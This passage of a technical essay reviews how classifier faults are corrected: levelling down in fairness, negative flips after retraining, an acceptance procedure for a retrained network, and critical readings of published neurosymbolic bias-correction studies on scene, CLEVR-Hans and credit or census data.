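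A separate minimum for each group is a better safeguard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that combining equality with such a minimum rules out leveling down the better-off group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) likewise adds a no-harm condition to group fairness. If the minimums are the original rates, both groups would need a recall of at least 90% to be equal. If the network cannot achieve that, the hospital has to accept a gap while it looks for better data.

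These arguments apply most clearly when one group's loss does not benefit the other. If a lender can make only 1,000 loans, approving more women means approving fewer men, so the lower rate for men is not levelling down, because women gain from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but conclude that the field rarely collects or reports the evidence needed to show when it is. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides whether results got worse for any group.

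### Negative flips

Researchers who study model updates call newly introduced errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) argues that reducing negative flips can matter as much in practice as reducing overall error. A user who has learned that the classifier is reliable on zebras has no reason to check its zebra predictions after an update.

Suppose that a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly. Retraining fixes 120 of its errors and breaks 150 of its right answers.

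| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 8,850 | 150 |
| Old network wrong | 120 | 880 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.7%. McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 270 inputs on which one network is right and the other wrong, because the rest do not favour either. If a fix and a new error were equally likely, each count would be about 135. With the usual correction for small samples, the statistic is

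(|150 − 120| − 1)² / (150 + 120) = 841 / 270 ≈ 3.1

The fall in accuracy is not significant at the usual 5% level, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). But McNemar's test does not measure the number of new errors, which make up 1.5% of all inputs. If retraining had fixed 150 inputs and broken 150, accuracy would be unchanged and the test would show no difference, but the negative flip rate would still be 1.5%.

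The totals also hide where the errors are. They could break down like this:

| Inputs | Number | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown striped equids | 100 | 80 | 0 | +80 points |
| Zebras | 200 | 0 | 60 | −30 points |
| Other striped animals | 300 | 5 | 45 | −13 points |
| Everything else | 9,400 | 35 | 45 | −0.1 points |

For zebras alone, McNemar's statistic is 58, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A breakdown by class may still be too coarse. If 50 of the 200 zebras were photographed at sunrise or sunset and account for 48 of the 60 new errors, the network now gets almost every zebra wrong in that light but has lost only 8 points of accuracy in ordinary daylight. When the inputs concern people, the breakdown should cover groups such as men and women within each class, because a new error affects someone who is ill differently from someone who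 is healthy.

Small groups can show differences by chance. With 50 groups and a 5% significance threshold, two or three will look significant even if the correction affected none of them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) notes that the measured gap between the best and worst groups is above zero even when the model performs equally well on all groups. To estimate how large a gap chance can produce, it resamples patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together because they are not independent.

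### Limiting new errors

Ordinary training reduces average error but does not protect any particular input. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), when a network is updated, its robustness can regress in the same way as its accuracy. The new network may still classify a photograph correctly but misclassify it after a slight pixel change that the old network tolerated. Comparing the two networks only on unaltered photographs would not reveal this.

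Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips with focal distillation, a variant of the penalty for departing from the old network's scores that also limits forgetting. It gives more weight to inputs that the old network classified correctly, so the new network is less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues also found that using an ensemble of networks as the old model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy, but this doesn't help if the old model is a single network already in use.

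The limit can also be an explicit constraint. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed number, then approximated this requirement with a distillation term. The paper's method, ReFrain, keeps the answer model unchanged and can only replace an answer with an abstention. It uses held-out images to set the threshold for abstaining, based on how many correct answers would be lost.

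A similar design could replace "zebra" with "unsure" when a detector finds a quagga. It could not assign a new wrong class to a photograph, but it could still withdraw correct answers for zebras in orange light. This design suits a classifier whose users can handle unanswered cases.

### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure decides whether the retrained network should replace the old one.

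1. Before retraining, assemble the tests and save the old network's prediction for every input in them. Write down the limits as well. An engineer who sees the results first may be tempted to choose limits that the new network happens to meet.
2. Test the fault on new cases that people have confirmed meet the antecedent. The conditional violation rate has to fall, and the new answers have to be right as well as permitted.
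3. Test the neighbours of the corrected cases by changing one condition of the rule at a time. For the quagga rule, these are striped animals that are not equids, brown horses without stripes, and ordinary zebras. Add the difficult cases near the boundary, such as foals and zebras in orange light. For rules about people, compare each group's results with its own earlier results to detect levelling down.
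4. Test every other class, including those that seem unrelated, and look at the new errors one by one. If they share a visible feature, find the cause before continuing.
5. Apply the limits on new errors. A lender or hospital might allow 0.5% overall and 2% in any class, with a stricter limit where errors are dangerous. The upper confidence limit should meet the requirement, not just the observed rate. For example, 10 new errors among 1,000 zebras is a rate of 1%, with an upper 95% limit of about 1.7%. With only 100 zebras, a single new error would give an upper limit of about 4.7%, so the class would fail a 2% limit for lack of data.
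6. Run the chosen network once on a final test set that nobody has used for training, choosing λ or investigating errors. If it fails and the engineer changes it in response, the next version needs a new final set.
7. Keep a way back to the old network. Save its weights together with its thresholds, image-processing code and any constraint layer, since the old weights may not work properly with new settings. Run both networks on incoming cases for a while, with only the old one's answers in use, and have people check the disagreements. Decide in advance which results after the switch would trigger a return, and try the return once before it is needed.

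Going back to the old network also restores the original fault. If that fault is dangerous, the procedure needs a temporary measure, such as having a person review every striped equid.

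## What published corrections achieved

The most detailed published reports of corrections cover scene classifiers that rely on the background, an image classifier that relies on colour, and decisions about people that vary with gender or race. Most report accuracy as well as the effect on the fault, which the quagga experiment did not. None counts the new errors that the correction introduced.

### Sky and desert roads

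Padalkar and colleagues tested their correction method, NeSyBiCor, on VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the network separately on six sets of classes from Places, a collection of scene photographs, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test photographs per class. Three of the sets had two classes, such as desert roads and streets, and three had three classes, such as bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens.

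NeSyFOLD then extracted rules from each network, and the researchers listed the concepts they did and did not want the rules for each class to use. For desert roads, the unwanted concepts were sky and buildings, and ground was a wanted one. They write these lists as logical constraints, but the loss does not give the constraints a degree of truth. It works on the network's filters instead:

1. The program finds the filters named "sky" that count in favour of "desert road" in the extracted rules.
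2. For each of these filters, it takes the ten training photographs that activate the filter most and averages the ten feature maps, each written out as a list of numbers.
3. It averages the results for all the sky filters. The outcome, s, is the concept vector for sky.
4. Retraining adds a second loss to the ordinary one. For every photograph and every filter in the last convolutional layer, with r as the filter's feature map, this loss contains

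λ_B × (sum of cos(r, b) over unwanted concepts b) − λ_G × (sum of cos(r, g) over wanted concepts g)

Here b and g are concept vectors such as s, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap. Lowering the loss pushes filters away from unwanted concepts and towards wanted ones. Padalkar and colleagues set λ_B to 0.05 and λ_G to 0.001, so an unwanted concept has 50 times the weight of a wanted one.

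A feature map records where in the photograph a filter responds, so the cosine depends more on location than on the pattern the filter detects. Suppose a map had only four cells, two at the top of the photograph and two at the bottom. If the vector for sky is (4, 3, 0, 0) and a filter for treetops produces (3, 4, 0, 0), their similarity is 0.96. Training would push the treetop filter away almost as strongly as a sky filter. A filter that detects sky reflected in a puddle at the bottom would have a similarity of 0, so training would not push it away.

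The filters also change during retraining. A network that can no longer use clear sky may start to use clouds, which the original vector matches poorly. It may also start to use an unwanted concept that had no filter, and so no vector, at the start. For this reason, the program extracts new rules every five epochs, computes new vectors and averages them with the old ones. If each update is a plain average of two vectors, the original sky vector makes up only an eighth of the result after three updates. The pressure against clear sky could weaken while the network learns to avoid clouds.

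After 50 epochs, the share of photographs that the rules classified using an unwanted concept had fallen by 58% on average. The rules for desert roads and streets no longer included sky. Rule sets shrank by about 65%. Accuracy stayed about the same for the two-class sets, fell for two of the three-class sets and rose for the third.

All of these figures, including the accuracy, describe the extracted rules. The 58% comes from the training photographs and may partly be due to the shorter rules, since a rule with fewer conditions is less likely to include an unwanted one. Fidelity also fell in some cases, so those new rules were a less reliable guide to the network than the old ones. Removing "sky" from the rules is therefore weaker evidence than a direct test of how often the networks mistook streets under an open sky for desert roads before and after the correction. Padalkar and colleagues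 did not report those error rates.

They suggest that a network with lower accuracy on the original photographs might do better on photographs from another source. This is plausible but untested. A control network, trained for another 50 epochs on the labels alone, would have shown how much the rules change without the second loss.

The method depends heavily on the expert's lists. Padalkar and colleagues warn that if a user bans "bed" for bedrooms, training will steer the filters away from detecting beds, and the network may have no other good way to recognise a bedroom. For two of the six sets, the share of photographs classified with a wanted concept also fell, so the rules were relying more on concepts that nobody had listed as wanted or unwanted.

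### Colour as a confounder

A heat map shows which part of an image a network relies on, but not whether the network uses that part's colour or its shape. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) illustrates this with ColorMNIST, in which each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A small convolutional network reached 100% accuracy in training and 23% in the test. It classified one 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. The heat map highlighted the digit, as it would for a network that classified the image correctly.

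For a harder test, they created CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with several objects in each. The smaller version has three classes:

| Class | What defines it | Confounder in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

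The validation images have the same confounders as the training images, but the test images do not. A large gap between validation and test accuracy therefore indicates that a network relies on the confounders.

Stammer and colleagues split the classifier in two. The first part, pretrained on similar scenes, turns an image into a table with one row per object and entries for its shape, size, material, colour and position. The second part predicts the class from this table. A user can now refer to "grey" directly, by marking the entries for grey as forbidden. For one image, the loss that enforces the ban is

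λ × Σ_d ( A_d × gradient of (Σ_k log y_k) with respect to z_d )²

where z_d is an entry in the table, A_d is 1 if the entry is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and y_k is the score for class k. The loss is high if a small change in a forbidden entry would change the scores.

Suppose that there are two classes, that class 1 has a score of p, and that being grey adds w to the input of the sigmoid. The gradient for the grey entry is then (1 − 2p)w. With p = 0.95 and w = 3, it is −2.7, and its square is 7.3. Training can lower the square by reducing w, which is the intended correction. It could also move p towards 0.5, but the ordinary loss opposes that. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero for any w, so it has no effect on images for which the network gives both classes equal scores.

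The experiments used two kinds of feedback. The stronger kind gave the network the relevant entries for every class, such as "large" and "cube" for the cube in class 1, and training penalised explanations that differed from those entries. For comparison, a conventional network received outlines of the relevant objects, and training pushed its heat maps towards them.

| Network and feedback | 3 classes: confounded images | 3 classes: clean images | 7 classes: confounded images | 7 classes: clean images |
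|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, none | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Conventional, outlines | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Two-part, none | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Two-part, relevant entries | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

With three classes, correcting the heat maps had almost no effect, while feedback on the table entries raised accuracy on clean images by nearly 10 points. But this feedback nearly gave the network the definition of each class. An expert who can give such feedback for every image could write a program that classifies the table and replaces the second part of the network.

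The single rule "never use grey" is closer to a real correction. A ban on every colour would have made class 3 impossible to learn. The grey rule raised accuracy on clean images of class 1 from 53% to 84%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally represented in the test set, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall result as a minor advantage, but it looks more like a successful correction with severe overcorrection. The results varied considerably between the five runs.

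The ban also leaves a loophole. Every object has exactly one of eight colours, so a network can ignore the grey entry and still recognise a grey object from the zeros in the other seven. Forbidding all eight colour entries for cubes would close the loophole without affecting the spheres in class 3.

Stammer and colleagues simulated the users, so the experiments do not show whether people would notice the confounder or describe it correctly. They also used a learning rate ten times higher with feedback on the entries than without it, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test the method on photographs, where it would be much harder to build a first part that reliably reads every object's attributes.

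### Measures of fairness

Researchers who correct a classifier's decisions about people must choose a measure of unequal treatment, and the results depend on their choice. A common test case is Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks* (Greco, Alberici and colleagues, 2023) reports figures which imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in these data earn that much.

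Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. The usual measure is the difference between the rates, here 0.20, with 0 as the ideal. Disparate impact is the ratio of the rates, here 0.36, with 1 as the ideal. A common rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least 0.8. When positive predictions are rare, the difference can be close to its ideal while the ratio is far from it. If a system flags 1% of one group and 0.1% of another for fraud, the difference is 0.009, but the ratio is 0.1.

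Neither measure depends on whether the predictions are correct. Suppose a network predicts a high income for 22% of the women, to match the men. Only 11% of the women actually have a high income, so about half of those predictions must be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness* (Kestel and Kern, 2025) reviews other definitions, including equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. When the groups' true rates differ, several of these definitions cannot all be satisfied at once, except in special cases, so someone has to choose between them before training starts.

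### Equal treatment in credit decisions

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first applied their correction cycle to simulated credit data. Each customer had four hidden qualities, such as stable income and restraint in spending, whose product determined the customer's true quality. The network received only observable facts, such as reported income and late payments. The simulation under-reported errors for women, so the data differed for men and women of equal true quality.

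After training on the labels, the network's average output differed between men and women by 0.64. The researchers then sorted the women by true quality into five groups of equal size, F₁ to F₅, did the same for the men, M₁ to M₅, and added five axioms. For i from 1 to 5,

∀x ∈ Fᵢ, y ∈ Mᵢ: D(x) ↔ D(y)

where D(x) means that the network predicts x will default. Further training reduced the disparity to less than 0.001. The article calls this number "disparity impact", but it cannot be the disparate impact ratio, whose ideal value is 1.

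The axioms require more than equal treatment of men and women. Each one covers every pair of a woman and a man in its fifth, so it holds fully only if everybody in that fifth gets the same prediction. If a fifth contains ten women and ten men, and the network predicts four defaults in each group, men and women fare equally, but the predictions still differ in 48 of the 100 pairs. A network that gave every customer the same prediction would satisfy all five axioms and have no disparity. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez give no accuracy for this experiment, so a reader cannot tell how far the network moved toward uniform predictions.

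They then tested the method on three real datasets, Adult, German (credit risk) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend). The groups were men and women in the first two and racial groups in the third. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons. Before the correction, the axioms had satisfaction levels below 0.5. Afterwards, the networks met the fairness thresholds from FNNC, an earlier method that adds fairness to the loss with Lagrange multipliers. They were also 7.1% more accurate than FNNC on average. Three details of the article affect how to interpret these results.

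**The definition of demographic parity.** The article prints the requirement as

P[h(X) = Y | A = a] = P[h(X) = Y]

where h(X) is the prediction, Y the true label and A the group. This says that the predictions are equally often right in every group, which Kestel and Kern call equality of accuracy. A perfect classifier for Adult satisfies it and still gives men nearly three times as many positive predictions as women. The next line of the article gives the correct condition, that the average prediction is the same in every group, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say that the reported measure is the difference between these averages. The first line is therefore probably a misprint, with a capital Y in place of a fixed value y, and the results need not be affected.

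**The power mean.** For "for all", a footnote gives the formula

(mean of truth^p)^(1/p)

As p grows, the printed formula approaches the highest truth value in the set, which suits "there exists", whereas the usual formula for the satisfaction level approaches the lowest. The experiments on real data used p = 5. At that value, if one pair has a truth value of 0.2 and another 0.9, the printed formula gives 0.78 and the correct one 0.30. Training with the printed formula would also concentrate on the pairs that already satisfy the axiom. The article's closing remarks state that the mean approaches the minimum, so the program may well have used the correct formula. A reimplementation that copies the formula from the footnote would repeat the error.

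Real data do not include a customer's true quality, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez formed similarity groups from the uncorrected network's scores, sorting each demographic group into fifths. This can remove a uniform bias. If the network rates every woman 0.1 too low, their order stays the same, and matching the top fifth of women with the top fifth of men cancels the difference. The method cannot remove a bias that changes the order. If the network wrongly penalises part-time work, a reliable woman who works part-time may land in the fourth fifth instead of the second. The axioms then preserve the mistake by requiring the network to treat her like men in the fourth fifth. Groups based on outside evidence, such as later repayment records, would be safer.

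### A single axiom for parity

Greco and colleagues replaced the five axioms with one:

∀x (Priv(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unpriv(x) → C(x))

Priv and Unpriv stand for the privileged and unprivileged groups, and C(x) means that the network gives x a positive prediction. In ordinary logic, this is a very weak constraint, requiring only that if everyone in one group gets a positive prediction, everyone in the other does too. A network that accepts 90% of men and 1% of women satisfies it, because it doesn't accept everyone in either group.

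The axiom becomes useful only because fuzzy logic turns each "for all" into an average, and each average has to cover only the group concerned. Suppose there are 60 men and 40 women, and the average score is 0.3 in both groups. The implication is true of anyone outside the group it mentions, so averaging over all 100 people gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 for the men's side and 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 for the women's, even though the groups fare equally. Averaging each side over its own group gives 0.3 for both. The reported results suggest that the program did something equivalent, but the printed axiom needs a guarded "for all", restricted to members of the group, to express parity.

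Greco and colleagues found that the Gödel implication worked best, contrary to the usual recommendation for Logic Tensor Networks. They argue that the antecedent, group membership, is fixed, so all of the gradient should go to the prediction. This explanation is incomplete, because the Reichenbach implication gives the same values as the Gödel one when Priv(x) is exactly 0 or 1. The two differ in the equivalence between the sides. When both sides are 0.3, the Gödel equivalence is fully true, so training does not change them. The Reichenbach equivalence has the same weakness as in the ban on using the sky. It rises if both sides move towards 0 or 1, so training continues to change the rate of positive predictions after the groups are equal. This would explain why accuracy fell noticeably under the other implications but not under Gödel.

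They also got the best results with p = 1, the ordinary average, and an axiom weight they chose separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio before | Ratio after | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| German | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.067 | 0.021 |

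The two corrected figures for Adult imply that the corrected network predicted a high income for roughly 24% of the men and 22% of the women. The correction therefore doubled the women's rate and cut the men's by about a quarter, so it narrowed the gap partly by levelling down. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a network with these rates cannot be more than about 91% accurate. The corrected network's accuracy was 82.3%, well below that limit, so fairness and accuracy could still improve together.

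The ratios and differences in the "before" columns are identical to those that Greco and colleagues give for the datasets' own labels. A network that is wrong about a fifth of the people in Adult would be unlikely to reproduce the labels' rates exactly in three datasets. The table therefore compares the corrected predictions with the labels and doesn't measure the axiom's effect on the network. The accuracy for German is also less impressive than it looks, since approving all 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom are good risks, would be 70% accurate.

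At similar levels of fairness, the single axiom did better than most published methods, but FNNC was more accurate on Adult. This complicates the earlier claim of a 7.1% average advantage over FNNC, though different settings may explain the disagreement.

### Counterfactual fairness

Parity between groups can hide unfairness to individuals. A lender could approve women and men at the same rate while rejecting reliable women and accepting unreliable ones. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had their gender been different. Because gender may have affected other entries in the person's record, the counterfactual record must change those too. For a woman applying to law school, it needs the test scores and grades she would have had as a man.

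Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, estimated such records with a generative model, which needs a diagram of what influences what. They trained a Logic Tensor Network on the labels for 1,500 epochs and then added the axiom

∀x: D(x) ↔ D(x′)

where x′ is the counterfactual version of x. This avoids the problem with the five axioms for credit, since each person is compared only with their own counterfactual. A second version has a separate axiom for each subgroup, such as black women, so that a small subgroup counts as much as a large one.

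The counterfactual gap in the next table is the average squared difference between the predictions for x and x′. If predictions are 0 or 1, the gap is the share of people whose decision would change. The conventional network in the table learned from both the real and counterfactual records, without axioms.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Gap in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
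| Adult, labels only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| Adult, one axiom | 75.8% | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Adult, subgroup axioms | 81.2% | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| Adult, conventional network | 82.5% | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| COMPAS, labels only | 67.1% | 0.156 | 0.208 |
| COMPAS, one axiom | 67.5% | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, subgroup axioms | 65.1% | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS, conventional network | 66.1% | 0.072 | 0.086 |

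On these two datasets, the axioms reduced the gap by 59% to 71%. The conventional network's gap was also less than half the gap after training on labels only, so most of that reduction did not require logic. The axioms lowered the gap further, but accuracy fell by about one point on both datasets with the subgroup version. On a third dataset, of law-school applicants, the subgroup axioms cut the gap from 0.096 to 0.001, while the prediction error rose by about 4%.

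In two rows of the COMPAS results, the worst subgroup has a smaller gap than the average of all subgroups, which should be impossible. This may be because the overall figure includes people who belong to neither of the racial groups that Heilmann and colleagues compared.

On the Adult dataset, one general axiom reduced the gap most for white men, the largest subgroup, but increased it for women in the "other" ethnic category. The subgroup axioms mostly prevented this, which is good evidence for writing a separate constraint for each group that a correction might neglect.

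Heilmann and colleagues then looked for features that people cannot change but that, if different, would have reversed an unfavourable prediction. For black defendants in COMPAS, the most prominent was age. An axiom that made the prediction independent of age for this group reduced the imbalance in age, but the imbalance grew for other features, especially the number of prior offences. In one run on Adult, the program added three such axioms in succession, for race, marital status and country of origin. The overall gap fell from 0.063 to 0.050 because gains elsewhere outweighed the harm to the worst subgroup, where the gap rose from 0.073 to 0.139.

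All of these results depend on the generative model, which produced the counterfactuals for both training and testing. If its causal diagram were wrong, both sets would be wrong in the same way. Heilmann and colleagues also compared their method with two others that generate their own counterfactuals, and they acknowledge that each method tends to do best on its own. A test with a different causal diagram would show how much the corrections depend on the original diagram.

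### The scale of the evidence

Kestel and Kern know of only four approaches that explicitly use neurosymbolic models to reduce bias, and three of them are the fairness studies described here.

VGG16 is the largest network in these cases, with about 138 million weights in its standard form, but NeSyBiCor corrected it for at most three classes at a time. The fairness networks, with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, have only roughly 7,000 weights for 14 inputs and 15,000 for 100 inputs. Greco and colleagues study only numerical features and exclude large language models. The results are therefore weak evidence about large pretrained models used as classifiers, in which a concept may be spread over many layers and a change to shared weights can affect far more tasks.

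The methods also have different scaling limits. NeSyBiCor depends on NeSyFOLD's rules, which lose accuracy quickly as classes are added, and on segmentation masks, which Padalkar and colleagues hope to generate with large vision models. The two-part network for CLEVR-Hans needs a component that reliably recognizes every attribute the user might want to ban. The five credit axioms apply to pairs of people, and a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men in the full Adult data form about 18 million pairs, so training has to rely on samples. The axioms of Greco and colleagues and of Heilmann and colleagues avoid this problem because the computation they require grows only in proportion to the number of people.

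### The cases compared

| Case | Fault | Constraint | Network | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padalkar and colleagues | Scene classes depend on background concepts such as sky | Lists of unwanted and wanted concepts for each class | VGG16, two or three classes | Rules used unwanted concepts 58% less often; their accuracy fell on two of six sets | The network's own errors on streets under open sky |
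| Stammer and colleagues, full feedback | Classes depend on colour or material | Relevant attributes given for every class | Two-part network, three or seven classes | Accuracy on clean images rose from 82% to 91% and from 91% to 95% | Real users and photographs |
| Stammer and colleagues, one rule | Class 1 depends on grey | Never use grey | The same, three classes | Class 1 rose from 53% to 84%; the other two fell by about 13 points on average | Whether the network still inferred grey from the other colours |
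| Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, simulated credit | Women and men of equal quality get different scores | Five axioms of equivalence between groups | Two hidden layers | Disparity fell from 0.64 to below 0.001 | Accuracy after correction |
| Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, real data | Positive predictions differ by gender or race | The same, with groups based on the network's scores | Two hidden layers | Met both fairness thresholds | Groups based on outside evidence |
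| Greco and colleagues | The same | One axiom of parity | Two hidden layers | Ratios of 0.95 to 0.97, with accuracy of 64% to 82% | Fairness of the network without the axiom |
| Heilmann and colleagues | Decisions change with a person's gender or race | Same decision for a person and their counterfactual | Two hidden layers | Counterfactual gap fell by 59% to 99% | Other causal diagrams |
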